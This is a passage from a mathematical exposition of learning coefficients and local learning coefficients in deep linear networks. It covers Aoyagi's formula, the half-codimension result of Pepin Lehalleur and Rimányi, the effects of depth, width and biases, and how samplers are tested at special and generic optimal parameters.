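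In the two-layer proof a single integer k, the rank of A, labelled the candidates for λ. Now we need to know how much rank disappears at each matrix. Suppose the widths increase from input to output, and let e_i be the number of independent input directions that survive as far as W_i and vanish there. The product is zero, so the e_i add up to m_0. If s_i directions survive after W_i, losing e_i of them there imposes e_i(m_i − s_i) conditions. Adding these up over the layers and halving gives the candidate, which rearranges to

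¼ [(m_1+e_1)² + ··· + (m_L+e_L)² − m_0² − ··· − m_L²]

For two layers, this is C(k)/2 with e_1 = m_0 − k and e_2 = k. The levelling rule makes the terms as equal as possible, which minimizes the sum of their squares because their total is fixed.

Counting conditions in this way proves only that λ is at most the smallest candidate. The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other patch gives a smaller value. Reordering the layers changes the counts but not their minimum. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that the minimum stays the same for the number of conditions, but they know of no elementary algebraic argument for it.

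### What depth does

Let every layer have width 4 and let the true matrix be zero. Each of the L matrices has 16 weights, so half the parameter count is 8L.

| Number of matrices L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| λ | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| θ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The coefficient stops falling at L = 4, because the narrowest layer has only four units to hand out. For constant width d and depth L ≥ d, each of d layers receives one unit and the other L−d receive none. Then

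λ = ¼ [d(d+1)² + (L−d)d² − (L+1)d²] = ¼ [d(d+1)² − (d+1)d²] = d(d+1)/4

and L has dropped out. A single matrix has λ = d²/2, so for a true matrix of zero, depth can cut λ by almost half but never by more.

Most of that reduction comes from the first few added layers. At width 100, λ is 5,000 for a single matrix, 3,750 for two, 2,750 for ten, and 2,525 for a hundred or more. When L divides d, the exact value is (1 + 1/L)d²/4. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi conclude that λ depends mainly on width and is not very sensitive to depth. Aoyagi stresses the decrease with depth instead, and counts it among the theoretical reasons why deep linear networks are effective. The formula supports both readings, but it gives little reason to use a hundred layers rather than a few.

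The gain also depends on the truth having low rank. These are the values of λ at width 4:

| True rank r | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At constant width d and true rank r, adding linear layers can reduce λ by at most m(m−1)/4, where m = d − r. This bound is zero when r is d or d−1, so extra layers do not reduce λ if real tasks need a rank that high.

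Adding hidden layers never increases λ, provided each new layer has at least r units. The part of λ that comes from the reduced widths doesn't depend on their order, so for this argument we can put the new matrix at the output end. Its entries are bounded, so it can enlarge the product by at most a constant factor, and every low-error parameter of the old network stays low-error. So λ can't exceed d_0d_L/2, the value for one matrix, however many layers and weights the network has.

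### The multiplicity keeps growing

λ stops changing once L reaches d, but θ keeps growing. For constant width d, a true matrix of zero and L > d, the theorem gives θ = d(L−d) + 1. At width 4 and depth 20, θ is therefore 65, compared with at most 2 for any two-layer network.

With numbers like that, the free energy contains −64 log log n, which at n = 10,000 is about −142, while λ log n is only 46. Their sum is negative, which makes no sense as a complexity penalty. The expansion is correct as n goes to infinity, but at this sample size the bounded remainder must be large enough to offset the log log n term.

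The case of width 1 can be worked out exactly. Let K be the square of a product of L weights, each uniform between −1 and 1. With x = ½ log(1/ε), the share of the prior with K < ε is

√ε (1 + x + x²/2! + ··· + x^(L−1)/(L−1)!)

The last term in the bracket gives λ = 1/2 and θ = L, as the theorem requires. But it exceeds the term before it only when x is more than L−1. With ε = 1/n, this requires n > e^(2(L−1)), or about 66 million observations for ten layers. With 10,000 observations and ten layers, the last term alone gives a share of 2.6 per cent, while the full expression gives 98 per cent. At that sample size, nearly every parameter in the prior produces a function indistinguishable from zero. So for deep, narrow networks, realistic data sets may never be large enough to show the behaviour that the exact coefficients describe.

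### Why very wide layers drop out

For the matrix leading into a layer of width m_i to send one direction to zero, about m_i numbers must vanish, so losing a direction at a narrow layer requires fewer zeros. When a layer's width is above the threshold S/ℓ, losing even one direction there requires more zeros than losing it elsewhere, so the largest part of the low-error region has no loss of rank at that layer. The square of the layer's width then cancels in the formula.

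When r = 0, raising the widths 12 and 13 in the earlier example to 1,000 each would add about a million weights but leave λ = 19.5 and θ = 3 unchanged. When r is positive, the input and output widths still affect λ through the term r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2, so only the widths of hidden layers can have no effect on it.

How wide a layer must be before it stops affecting λ depends on the rest of the network. With two matrices, 90 inputs, 90 outputs and a true matrix of zero, a hidden layer affects λ until its width reaches about 180. If the network instead has ten layers of width 90, counting the input and output, the threshold falls to 900/9 = 100, so an eleventh layer of width 101 has no effect. The threshold is lower because the loss of rank is spread over many narrow layers, and the loss at each one is small.

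### Bias terms and ReLU

The theorem above covers networks without biases. In the 2025 paper, Aoyagi adds a bias vector to every layer and proves that λ rises by d_L/2, half the output dimension, while θ stays the same.

The reason is short. A linear network with biases computes a matrix times x plus one constant vector, and that vector is

b_L + W_L b_(L−1) + W_L W_(L−1) b_(L−2) + ··· + W_L···W_2 b_1

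We can use this sum as a coordinate in place of b_L without changing any volume. If the inputs vary enough to separate a constant from a linear term, K is then comparable to the old squared distance between matrices plus d_L plain squares, each of which adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The hidden biases b_1, ..., b_(L−1) no longer appear in K, so they add nothing to the learning coefficient.

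For the five-matrix network of width 4 with r = 0, the biases add 20 parameters. Half the parameter count rises from 40 to 50, and λ from 5 to 7. (One sentence in the paper calls the H^(1) units inputs, which would make the addition half the input dimension. The paper's equations leave no doubt that they are outputs.)

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and obtains λ as a sum of reduced-rank values, one for each group of hidden units.

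### Do these values explain double descent?

In experiments on double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Aoyagi writes that the theoretical values for deep linear networks explain this, and describes it as generalisation error and training error decreasing together. KAKEN contains a stronger claim, that the values make it possible to prove double descent theoretically. The argument is that people expected more complex models to generalise worse, but the learning coefficients show that the error falls as layers are added.

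The exact values support that last statement, within the limits above. As depth increases at constant width, λ/n falls and then stays level, so there is no double descent.

Widening the network instead gives a different curve, which also has no second descent. The table shows λ for six inputs, six outputs and true rank 3. The deeper network has two hidden layers, both of width H.

| Hidden width H | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
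|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Two hidden layers | 13.5 | 14 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 18 |

When H is below 3, neither network can represent the truth, and most of the error comes from the poor fit. As H increases, the error falls until H reaches the true rank, then rises slowly to 18/n and stays there for every larger H, whereas the classical U-shaped curve keeps rising.

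Such a formula could hardly show a peak, because G(n) ≈ λ/n describes a fixed network as the number of observations goes to infinity. The peak occurs where the number of parameters is comparable to the number of observations, and studies of double descent in linear models work in that regime. In *過適合と二重降下現象*, for example, Kunitomo and Mochizuki (2026) simulate linear regressions with more explanatory variables than data points.

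Aoyagi's theorem also does not determine the training error. By Watanabe's equations of state, the expected Bayes training error at β = 1, measured from the sample entropy, is (λ − 2ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. The theorem gives λ and θ but not ν, so it is not enough by itself to prove that the training and generalization errors fall together.

These values also do not apply to a network trained to a single best-fitting parameter. When every width is 4, maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares at any depth, so its expected error is 8/n whether the network has one layer or fifty. The Bayesian error falls from 8/n to 5/n only because the prior puts more weight near low-rank products as factors are added. When gradient descent stops short of the optimum, or when there are several optima, it can lead a multilayer network and a single matrix to different solutions even though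 the two can compute the same functions, as Shimizu and Aoyagi point out in *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks*.

The theorem explains why a Bayesian network's error does not rise steeply when the network has far more weights than it needs, at least when data are plentiful. Half the parameter count grows without limit as one adds layers or hidden units, but λ never exceeds d_0d_L/2. Explaining the peak in error and the fall after it requires a theory in which the number of parameters grows with the amount of data.

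## The coefficient is half a codimension

Aoyagi's formula gives λ for every deep linear network, but its active set and rounding term do not suggest what λ measures. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi began their project in order to understand the formula better, and they found a much shorter description. Let C be the codimension of the set of optimal parameters, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of parameters that reproduce the true matrix exactly. Then

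λ = C/2

This explains why λ stops changing as a network gets deeper. For layers of width 4 and a true matrix of zero, the values of λ from the previous section imply these dimensions:

| Number of matrices L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
| Dimension of the optimal set | 0 | 20 | 37 | 54 | 70 |
| Codimension C | 16 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| λ | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |

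The third matrix adds 16 weights, but the optimal set gains 17 dimensions, so λ falls by 1/2. The fifth matrix adds 16 weights and 16 dimensions, so λ does not change.

### Why half the codimension is a ceiling

The earlier proof that λ ≤ d/2 used a ball of low-error parameters around one optimal parameter. A tube around the optimal set gives a better bound. Near a smooth point of the set, we can use coordinates x along it and C coordinates y that measure displacement from it. K is zero at y = 0 and never negative, so it is at most a constant times ‖y‖². Every parameter with ‖y‖ below a suitable constant times √ε then has an error below ε. These parameters fill a tube with volume proportional to ε^(C/2), so λ ≤ C/2. In a regular model the optimal set is a single point, so C = d and the bound is again d/2.

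The low-error set can be much larger than the tube. For K = a⁴, the optimal set is the point a = 0, so C/2 = 1/2, but λ = 1/4 because K grows slowly near 0. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives the example K = (x² + y² + z²)^k, where λ = 3/(2k). The optimal set is the origin for every k, so C/2 is always 3/2, which equals λ only when k = 1.

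Jaudon also has a short proof of the ceiling that shows when equality holds. Write K as a sum of squares f_1² + ... + f_m², and consider polynomial curves in parameter space,

w(t) = w_0 + w_1t + ··· + w_nt^n

For a curve w(t) of degree n, making every f_i(w(t)) vanish through order t^n imposes a number of independent conditions on the curve's coefficients. Dividing this number by n+1, the number of orders, gives a ratio whose minimum over all n is 2λ. When n = 0, the curve is a point and the conditions place it in the optimal set, so the ratio is the codimension C of that set. Therefore 2λ ≤ C, with equality exactly when curves of higher degree never need fewer than C conditions per order.

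For K = a²b² there is one function, f = ab. If a(t) starts at order t^i, then f vanishes through order t^n only if b(t) starts at order t^(n+1−i) or later. This gives i conditions on a(t) and n+1−i on b(t). The total is n+1, or one per order, whatever i is. Hence 2λ = 1, which is also the codimension of the two axes.

### Two layers

With two layers and a true matrix of zero, the optimal parameters are the pairs with BA = 0. By the earlier count of conditions, the pairs in which A has rank k have codimension

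C(k) = (H−k)(M−k) + kN

Since λ is half the smallest C(k), the half-codimension rule was already implicit in the 2005 theorem.

Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, open with the case of 2×2 matrices. The set of pairs with BA = 0 has three components:

- A = 0, with codimension 4.
- B = 0, with codimension 4.
- A and B both have rank at most 1, and B sends the image of A to zero. This component has codimension 3.

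They call the last component the "main reason" for BA = 0 because it is the largest. It has dimension 5 in an 8-dimensional space, so half its codimension is 3/2, the familiar value of λ.

### Sorting the parameters of a deep network

With more than two layers, the ranks of the individual matrices no longer describe a parameter well enough. In a network with widths 2, 3, 2 and 3, for example, W_1 and W_2 can both have rank 2 while their product W_2W_1 has rank 1. The rank pattern therefore lists the ranks of all products of consecutive matrices.

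Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi allow a change of basis at every layer, including the input and the output, which replaces W_j by G_jW_jG_(j−1)⁻¹. Two parameters belong to the same class if such a change turns one into the other. A 1972 theorem of Peter Gabriel implies that there are only finitely many classes, each with its own rank pattern. This finiteness depends on the matrices forming a chain. When a single square matrix maps a space to itself, one change of basis acts on both sides, and there are infinitely many classes because the eigenvalues can vary continuously.

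Every class contains a parameter whose matrices consist of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The units of such a network split into disjoint threads. A thread starts at a unit in some layer i and passes through one unit in each layer up to some layer j. The rank of the product from one layer to another is the number of threads that pass through both. The whole product is zero exactly when no thread runs from the input to the output.

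The threads also give the codimension of the class. Take a thread from layer i to layer j and another from layer u to layer v. The pair adds one condition if

i < u ≤ j+1 ≤ v

In that case, a small change to W_(j+1) can connect the end of the thread that stops at j to the other thread, and no change of basis can undo the connection. For two 2×2 matrices of rank 1 with BA = 0, the threads run from 0 to 0, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 2. Three pairs satisfy the inequalities, so the codimension is again 3: (0 to 0, 1 to 2), (0 to 1, 1 to 2) and (0 to 1, 2 to 2). The six classes of the 2×2 network with a zero product have codimensions 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 8.

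The set of zero products is a union of finitely many classes, so its codimension is the smallest of theirs. This codimension is the same over the real and complex numbers because every class contains a choice of layer matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. The agreement matters because λ depends only on real parameters, and real solution sets can be much smaller than complex ones. For example, x² + y² + z² = 0 defines a surface over the complex numbers but a single point over the reals.

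### The integer programme

The number of classes grows quickly with width and depth, so comparing them all becomes impractical. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that only a few classes can be the largest.

Suppose the widths increase from input to output, m_0 ≤ m_1 ≤ ... ≤ m_L. One can then arrange the units so that every thread is a horizontal line. The top m_0 rows have a unit in every layer, and each must have at least one gap, or a thread would run from the input to the output. If a row has two gaps, closing one gives a larger class whose product is still zero and whose closure contains the old class. So in a largest class, each of the top m_0 rows has exactly one gap. By the same reasoning, the remaining rows have none.

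All that remains is to decide where the gaps go. If e_i of them lie just before layer i, the codimension is

G = the sum over i of e_i (m_i − m_0 + e_1 + ··· + e_i)

where the e_i are non-negative whole numbers that add up to m_0. Minimising G is a quadratic integer programme: the function is quadratic, and the variables must be whole numbers. G is the same count of conditions that led to the levelling rule in the previous section, with e_i as the number of directions lost at W_i. The argument about gaps adds the proof that no class outside this family has a smaller codimension.

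For widths 2, 2 and 3, the programme has two variables with e_1 + e_2 = 2, and

G = e_1² + e_1e_2 + e_2² + e_2

There are only three cases to try:

| e_1, e_2 | G | Optimal parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | W_1 = 0 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | W_1 has rank 1, and W_2 sends its image to zero |
| 0, 2 | 6 | W_1 is invertible, and W_2 = 0 |

The minimum is 4 and two choices reach it. The optimal set therefore has two largest components, and λ = 2.

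### Reordering the layers

With the wide layer in the middle, the widths are 2, 3 and 2. The network has 12 weights instead of 10, and its optimal set has two components instead of three. Both components have a zero product, and W_1 has rank at most 1 in one while W_2 has rank at most 1 in the other. The parameters with W_1 = 0 no longer form a separate component. Since W_2 is a 2×3 matrix, it always sends some direction to zero, and W_1 can move away from zero along that direction without changing the product.

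Both components have codimension 4, so λ is still 2. The two extra weights only make the optimal set two dimensions larger. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that when the true matrix is zero, reordering the widths never changes C or the number of largest components. They found this surprising because the number of weights, the total number of components and the number of classes can all change.

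Their proof attaches a power series to each network. Let

P_s = 1/((1−q)(1−q²)···(1−q^s))

with P_0 = 1. A class of codimension c contributes q^c, multiplied by one factor P_s for each type of thread that occurs s times. The sum over all classes, whether or not their product is zero, turns out to be

P_(d_0) P_(d_1) ··· P_(d_L)

This identity comes from equivariant cohomology, a branch of topology for spaces with symmetries. The identity has one factor per layer, so the order of the layers does not matter.

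The remaining step is to separate out the zero products. If a class has s threads that run from input to output, removing them leaves a class with a zero product in a network whose widths are all lower by s. The codimension stays the same. Let Q(d_0, ..., d_L) be the sum over the classes with a zero product. Then

P_(d_0) ··· P_(d_L) = the sum over s of P_s Q(d_0−s, ..., d_L−s)

One can solve these equations for Q, starting with the smallest widths. The left-hand side does not depend on the order of the layers, so neither does Q. The lowest power of q in Q is q^C, and its coefficient is the number of largest components.

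The network with one weight in each of two layers has four classes. If neither a nor b is zero, there is one thread and the codimension is 0. If exactly one of them is zero, there are two threads and the codimension is 1, which happens in two ways. If both are zero, there are three threads and the codimension is 2. The identity becomes

1/(1−q) + 2q/(1−q)² + q²/(1−q)³ = 1/(1−q)³

and multiplying through by (1−q)³ confirms it. Leaving out the class with a nonzero product gives Q = 2q + 5q² + ···. The leading term 2q corresponds to two components of codimension 1, the two axes.

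Koncki and Rimányi later described the largest components explicitly for widths in any order. They take a narrowest layer, k, and distribute its d_k units among the other layers, e_i to layer i. The resulting class has codimension

the sum of e_i(d_i − d_k) over i, plus the sum of e_ie_j over i ≤ j

This expression does not depend on the order of the layers other than k. But Koncki and Rimányi still use the earlier result to show that no other class has a smaller codimension. For widths 2, 3, 2 and 3, the minimum codimension is 4, and three choices reach it. In one of the three components, W_3 has rank at most 1 (two conditions), W_2W_1 has rank at most 1 (one condition), and W_3 sends the image of W_2W_1 to zero (one condition).

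### A true matrix of positive rank

If the true matrix has rank r, exactly r threads run from input to output. Removing them shows that the set of parameters whose product has rank r has the same codimension, C_0, as the zero-product set with all widths lowered by r.

But an optimal parameter must reproduce the true matrix itself, not merely its rank. The d_L×d_0 matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(d_0 + d_L − r), and the product has to match the true matrix in each of those directions. So

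C = C_0 + r(d_0 + d_L − r)

Moving a hidden layer to either end can change λ, because the added term contains the input and output widths. Rearranging only the hidden layers never changes it. For example, subtracting r = 1 from the widths 2, 2 and 3 leaves 1, 1 and 2, for which C_0 = 1 in any order. In the order 2, 2, 3, the added term is 4, so C = 5 and λ = 5/2. In the order 2, 3, 2, the added term is 3, so C = 4 and λ = 2.

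If r equals the smallest width, C_0 is zero and the optimal set is smooth.

### What the equality rests on

The value of C and the inequality λ ≤ C/2 do not depend on Aoyagi's work, but the proof that λ = C/2 does. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi translate Aoyagi's formula into their notation and find that it equals half their expression for C. Their results therefore independently confirm that λ is no larger than Aoyagi's value, but they do not independently rule out a smaller λ. Doing so would require a separate proof that no part of the low-error set contributes more volume than the tube.

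For two matrices, the recursive blow-ups provide such a proof. *Dead Directions* reports an explicit resolution that gives the exact λ and θ for up to three matrices, and lists four or more as an open problem for its method. With four or more, the lower bound on λ still appears to depend on Aoyagi's blow-ups.

The two papers disagree about the multiplicity. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print

ℓ² {S/ℓ} (1 − {S/ℓ})

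where the braces denote the fractional part. This works out to a(ℓ−a), whereas Aoyagi has a(ℓ−a) + 1. The example K = a²b² settles the matter. All three widths are 1, so ℓ = 2, S = 3 and a = 1. The printed formula gives 1 and Aoyagi's gives 2. The zeta function of this K has a double pole, so Aoyagi's formula is right. The version without the "+1" also gives zero whenever S/ℓ is a whole number, as for the 2×2 network, and no pole has order zero. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi took the multiplicity from Aoyagi's theorem instead of deriving it, so the slip does not affect their result on λ.

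Pepin Lehalleur, Koncki and Rimányi use θ for the number of largest components, which equals the multiplicity for two-layer networks but not in general. In the levelling rule, θ is the number of ways to choose which a of the ℓ layers end up one unit higher than the others. For a network with three layers of width 4, six of width 5 and three of width 6, and a true matrix of zero, C is 12, ℓ = 8 and a = 2. There are then 28 largest components, while the multiplicity is 2 × 6 + 1 = 13.

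### Mildly singular

A learning coefficient can fall because the optimal set gains dimensions or because K becomes flatter around it. In linear networks, only the added dimensions lower λ. When the true rank of the 2×2 network drops from 2 to 0, the dimension of the optimal set rises from 4 to 5, and λ falls from 2 to 3/2. K is also flatter at the origin, where it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance in any direction. But in eight dimensions, this flatness alone accounts for a low-error region with volume proportional to ε^(8/4) = ε², which is negligible for small ε compared with the tube's ε^(3/2). Crossings between components can raise θ, as in a²b², but they do not bring λ below C/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" for this reason.

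A small change to the smallest network is enough to break the rule. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Giacomo Graziani considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, in which the hidden unit raises its input to the power p. The network computes ba^p x^p, so K is proportional to (ba^p)². If the true function is not zero, the optimal set is a smooth curve, and λ = 1/2. If the true function is zero, the optimal set consists of the two axes and still has codimension 1. But for p of 2 or more,

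λ = 1/(2p)

With the weights between −1 and 1, the zeta function is the product of 2/(2ps+1) and 2/(2s+1), up to a constant factor. Its largest pole is at −1/(2p) and is simple, so θ = 1.

The optimal set is the same as for the linear network ab, so counting dimensions cannot distinguish them. But across the axis a = 0, K grows like a^(2p) instead of a². The difference also appears in Jaudon's curves. To make b(t)a(t)^p vanish through order t^n, it is enough for a(t) to start at order (n+1)/p, rounded up. That takes about 1/p conditions per order, which is below the codimension of 1. For p = 3, with K = (ba³)², the set where K < 0.0001 fills about 32 per cent of the square, compared with 5.6 per cent for the linear network.

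Graziani's note also shows that if the derivative of the map from weights to functions has its maximum rank at every optimal parameter, then λ is half that rank, as one would expect from counting dimensions, and θ = 1. For ab, the derivative vanishes only where the axes cross, while for ba^p with p ≥ 2 it vanishes along the whole axis a = 0. Linear networks are unusual because the half-codimension rule holds for them even when the derivative loses rank.

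This limits what one can learn from experiments on linear networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that linear networks do not show the full range of degeneracy possible in other models, and that one should consider this before extending results to other settings. An estimator of λ can perform well on every linear network without having been tested on a model like ba^p, in which K is flat along an entire component of the optimal set.

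## Different optimal parameters of one network have different local coefficients

Aoyagi's formulas give λ, which is the smallest local learning coefficient (LLC) of any optimal parameter. But training leaves a network at one optimal parameter, whose LLC may be higher. Lau and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the LLC to differ much between the optimal parameters of a deep linear network, but that they were not certain.

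The LLC can differ between optimal parameters even when the network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and the true matrix is zero. At the origin, where A and B are both zero, the LLC is λ = 3/2. The network also computes the zero map when A is invertible and B is zero. Near such a point A stays invertible, so ‖BA‖² lies between two constant multiples of ‖B‖², which is a sum of four squares. The LLC there is therefore 4/2 = 2.

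### The two-layer formula

Let (A, B) be any optimal parameter with BA = 0, where A has rank a and B has rank b. Since B maps the image of A to zero, a + b is at most H. The method used to remove the true rank in the proof of the 2005 theorem can also be applied here, once to A and once to B.

Near this parameter, some a×a block of A is invertible. Changes of basis at the input and in the hidden layer, which depend analytically on A, turn A into

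[ I, 0 ; 0, Q ]

where I is a×a, and Q is an (H−a)×(M−a) matrix that vanishes at the optimal parameter. The change at the input only multiplies BA by an invertible matrix, so the ideal stays the same. B absorbs the change in the hidden layer and becomes [C, D], where C has a columns. The product is then [C, DQ], and the aN entries of C are plain coordinates.

D has rank b, so the same steps from the output side turn it into [ I, 0 ; 0, U ], where U is (N−b)×(H−a−b). Let Q_1 be the first b rows of the transformed Q and Q_2 the others. DQ now consists of Q_1 on top of UQ_2, and Q_1 supplies another b(M−a) plain coordinates. What remains is ‖UQ_2‖² near the point where both matrices are zero. Therefore

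LLC = (aN + bM − ab)/2 + (the zero-truth coefficient for M−a, H−a−b and N−b)

and the multiplicity is that of the leftover network. We can use the global coefficient of the leftover network because, with a true matrix of zero, the origin has the smallest LLC. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) uses the same fact for homogeneous ideals in general.

The six classes of the 2×2 network have these values:

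| Rank of A | Rank of B | Plain coordinates | Leftover widths | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

The number of plain coordinates is also the rank of the derivative of the map from (A, B) to BA. When A is invertible, this rank is constant nearby, and the rank theorem in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives the same LLC. When A and B both have rank 1, the derivative has rank 3 at the optimal parameter but rank 4 at some parameters nearby, so the theorem does not apply. The LLC is still half the rank at the optimal parameter, or 3/2.

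The two-layer formula for the LLC can be written more briefly using C(k) = (H−k)(M−k) + kN, the codimension of the set of optimal parameters at which A has rank k. The learning coefficient λ is half the smallest C(k), and the LLC is half the smallest C(k) with k limited to the range from a to min(M, H−b). These limits hold because a small change to a matrix can raise its rank but not lower it. At nearby optimal parameters, A therefore has rank at least a, and B has rank at least b, which limits the rank of A to H−b.

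In the 6×6×6 network, if a + b = 6, only k = a is allowed, so the LLC is 18, 15.5, 14, 13.5, 14, 15.5 or 18 as a goes from 0 to 6. The network can therefore compute the same function with an LLC of 13.5 at one optimal parameter and 18, the value for ordinary regression, at another.

When the true rank r is positive, D(j) from the earlier count of conditions replaces C(k), and j runs from a to the smaller of M and H+r−b. In the 6×6×6 network with true rank 3, the LLC is 17 at most of the optimal parameters and 18 at those where A or B is invertible.

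### Which optimal parameter does training reach?

In the 2×2 network, the optimal parameters with LLC 2 form two four-dimensional sets, while most optimal parameters with LLC 3/2 lie on a five-dimensional set. In a linear network of any depth, every point on a largest component of the optimal set has LLC λ, because the LLC there is at most half the component's codimension, which equals λ, and cannot be lower than λ. With enough data, the posterior therefore concentrates near optimal parameters with LLC λ.

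Gradient descent can end at different optimal parameters depending on where it starts. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant, because both terms change at the same rate for any loss that depends only on BA. If the true matrix is zero and gradient flow minimises K, then BA = 0 at the end, so AAᵀ and BᵀB act on perpendicular subspaces of the hidden layer. The final rank of A is therefore the number of negative eigenvalues that BᵀB − AAᵀ had at the start, and the final rank of B is the number of positive ones.

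If A starts out much larger than B in every direction, all the eigenvalues are negative, and training ends with A invertible and B zero. This can also happen without a deliberate imbalance. If all eight initial weights of the 2×2 network are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred at zero, the two eigenvalues have the same sign with probability 1 − π/4, or about 21 per cent, so roughly one run in five ends at an optimal parameter with an LLC of 2.

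### Nearby optimal parameters

Along the line A = tI, B = 0, the LLC is 2 for every nonzero t and drops to 3/2 at t = 0. The LLC cannot jump up at a single point, because every optimal parameter w_0 has a neighbourhood in which no other optimal parameter has a smaller LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list this property, called lower semicontinuity, among the general properties of the threshold.

If a ball around w_0 is small enough, the integral of K^(−c) over it is finite for every c below the LLC at w_0. Any other optimal parameter in that ball is the center of a smaller ball inside it, and the integral over the smaller ball is also finite. The LLC at that parameter is therefore at least as large as the LLC at w_0.

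The neighbourhood must be smaller for some parameters than for others. At A = tI, B = 0, the nearest singular A is at distance |t|. A ball with a larger radius includes part of the five-dimensional set, so its low-error volume shrinks with exponent 3/2 instead of 2. *From Global to Local* uses Lau and colleagues' definition of the LLC estimator, which therefore requires a neighbourhood in which no optimal parameter has a smaller LLC than the one at the centre. In a real network, nobody knows in advance how small this neighbourhood must be.

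Semicontinuity compares the thresholds at different points of one fixed K. If K changes, the threshold at a fixed point can fall suddenly. Jaudon gives the family x² + y² + z² + tz, whose real threshold at the origin is 3/2 for t = 0 and 1 for every other t. At t = 0 the zero set is a single point, and for any other t it is a sphere through that point. Semicontinuity alone therefore does not determine how the LLC at a fixed parameter responds to a small change in the true function.

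### Deep networks

Depth widens the range of LLCs. In a network of five 4×4 matrices with a true matrix of zero, some of the matrices can be zero and the others invertible. Neighbouring layers can absorb the invertible matrices, so the LLC is the λ of a network made up of the zero matrices alone. With one, two, three, four and five zero matrices, the LLC is 8, 6, 5.5, 5 and 5 respectively. With a hundred 100×100 matrices, the LLC is 5,000 if one matrix is zero and the rest are invertible, while the whole network's λ is 2,525.

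For optimal parameters in general, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland give a rule in the August 2026 revision of *From Global to Local*. It covers networks whose layers all have the same width d:

1. Write down the rank pattern of the optimal parameter.
2. Find every rank pattern that is at least as large in each entry, has the same end-to-end rank r, and is maximal, meaning that no larger pattern has that end-to-end rank.
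3. Compute the codimension of the class of each maximal pattern, take the smallest, add r(2d−r) and halve the result.

The rule uses larger patterns because a class comes arbitrarily close to a parameter exactly when each of the parameter's ranks is no larger than the corresponding rank of the class, a standard fact that Koncki and Rimányi recall. The maximal patterns correspond to the components of the optimal set that pass through the parameter. The rule therefore gives half the codimension of the largest of these components, which is half the local codimension.

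Equal widths also allow a simpler calculation. Let m = d − r. Each component has its own list e_1, ..., e_L of the numbers of input directions lost at each matrix, which add up to m. The component passes through a given optimal parameter if, for every run of consecutive layers, the sum of their e's is at most d minus the rank of their product. The rule then becomes

LLC = r(2d−r)/2 + ¼ (m² + e_1² + ··· + e_L²)

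for the permitted list with the smallest sum of squares. If every list is permitted, the best choice makes the e's as equal as possible, which is the levelling rule for λ. The ranks at a particular parameter may rule out that choice.

For example, three 4×4 matrices can have product zero when W_1 and W_2 have rank 3 and W_3 has rank 1. If W_2W_1 has rank 3, then e_1 + e_2 can be at most 1. The best lists are 1, 0, 3 and 0, 1, 3, and the LLC is (16 + 10)/4 = 6.5. If W_2W_1 has rank 2, the list 1, 1, 2 is allowed and the LLC is (16 + 6)/4 = 5.5, which is λ. The individual matrices have the same ranks in both cases, so finding the LLC requires the whole rank pattern.

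### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland test samplers at two kinds of optimal parameter, because a sampler may do well at one and badly at the other.

At a special parameter, every layer has rank r, the lowest rank at which the network can represent the true matrix. All products of consecutive layers then have rank r too, so every list of e's is permitted and the LLC equals λ. This equality also follows without the rule for general optimal parameters. Removing the true rank turns a special parameter into the origin of a network whose true matrix is zero, and the origin always has the smallest LLC.

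Special parameters often have multiplicity θ greater than 1, but not always, contrary to the paper's claim. Aoyagi's formula gives θ = 1 whenever the number of matrices L divides d − r, as in the 2×2 network with a true matrix of zero.

To make a generic parameter, Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a rank between 1 and d for each layer, build a matrix of zeros and ones with that rank, and shuffle its rows and columns. They start again if the product of all the layers is zero. They then apply a random change of basis at every layer, including the input and the output. This hides the zeros and ones but preserves the rank pattern, so the LLC stays the same. Their search for maximal patterns became too slow for large networks, which limited the generic tests to networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

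"Generic" is slightly misleading, since a typical point on a largest component also has an LLC of λ. The procedure can produce these typical points, and even special ones, but it can also produce parameters with a higher LLC, for which Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound.

### How much of the rule is proved?

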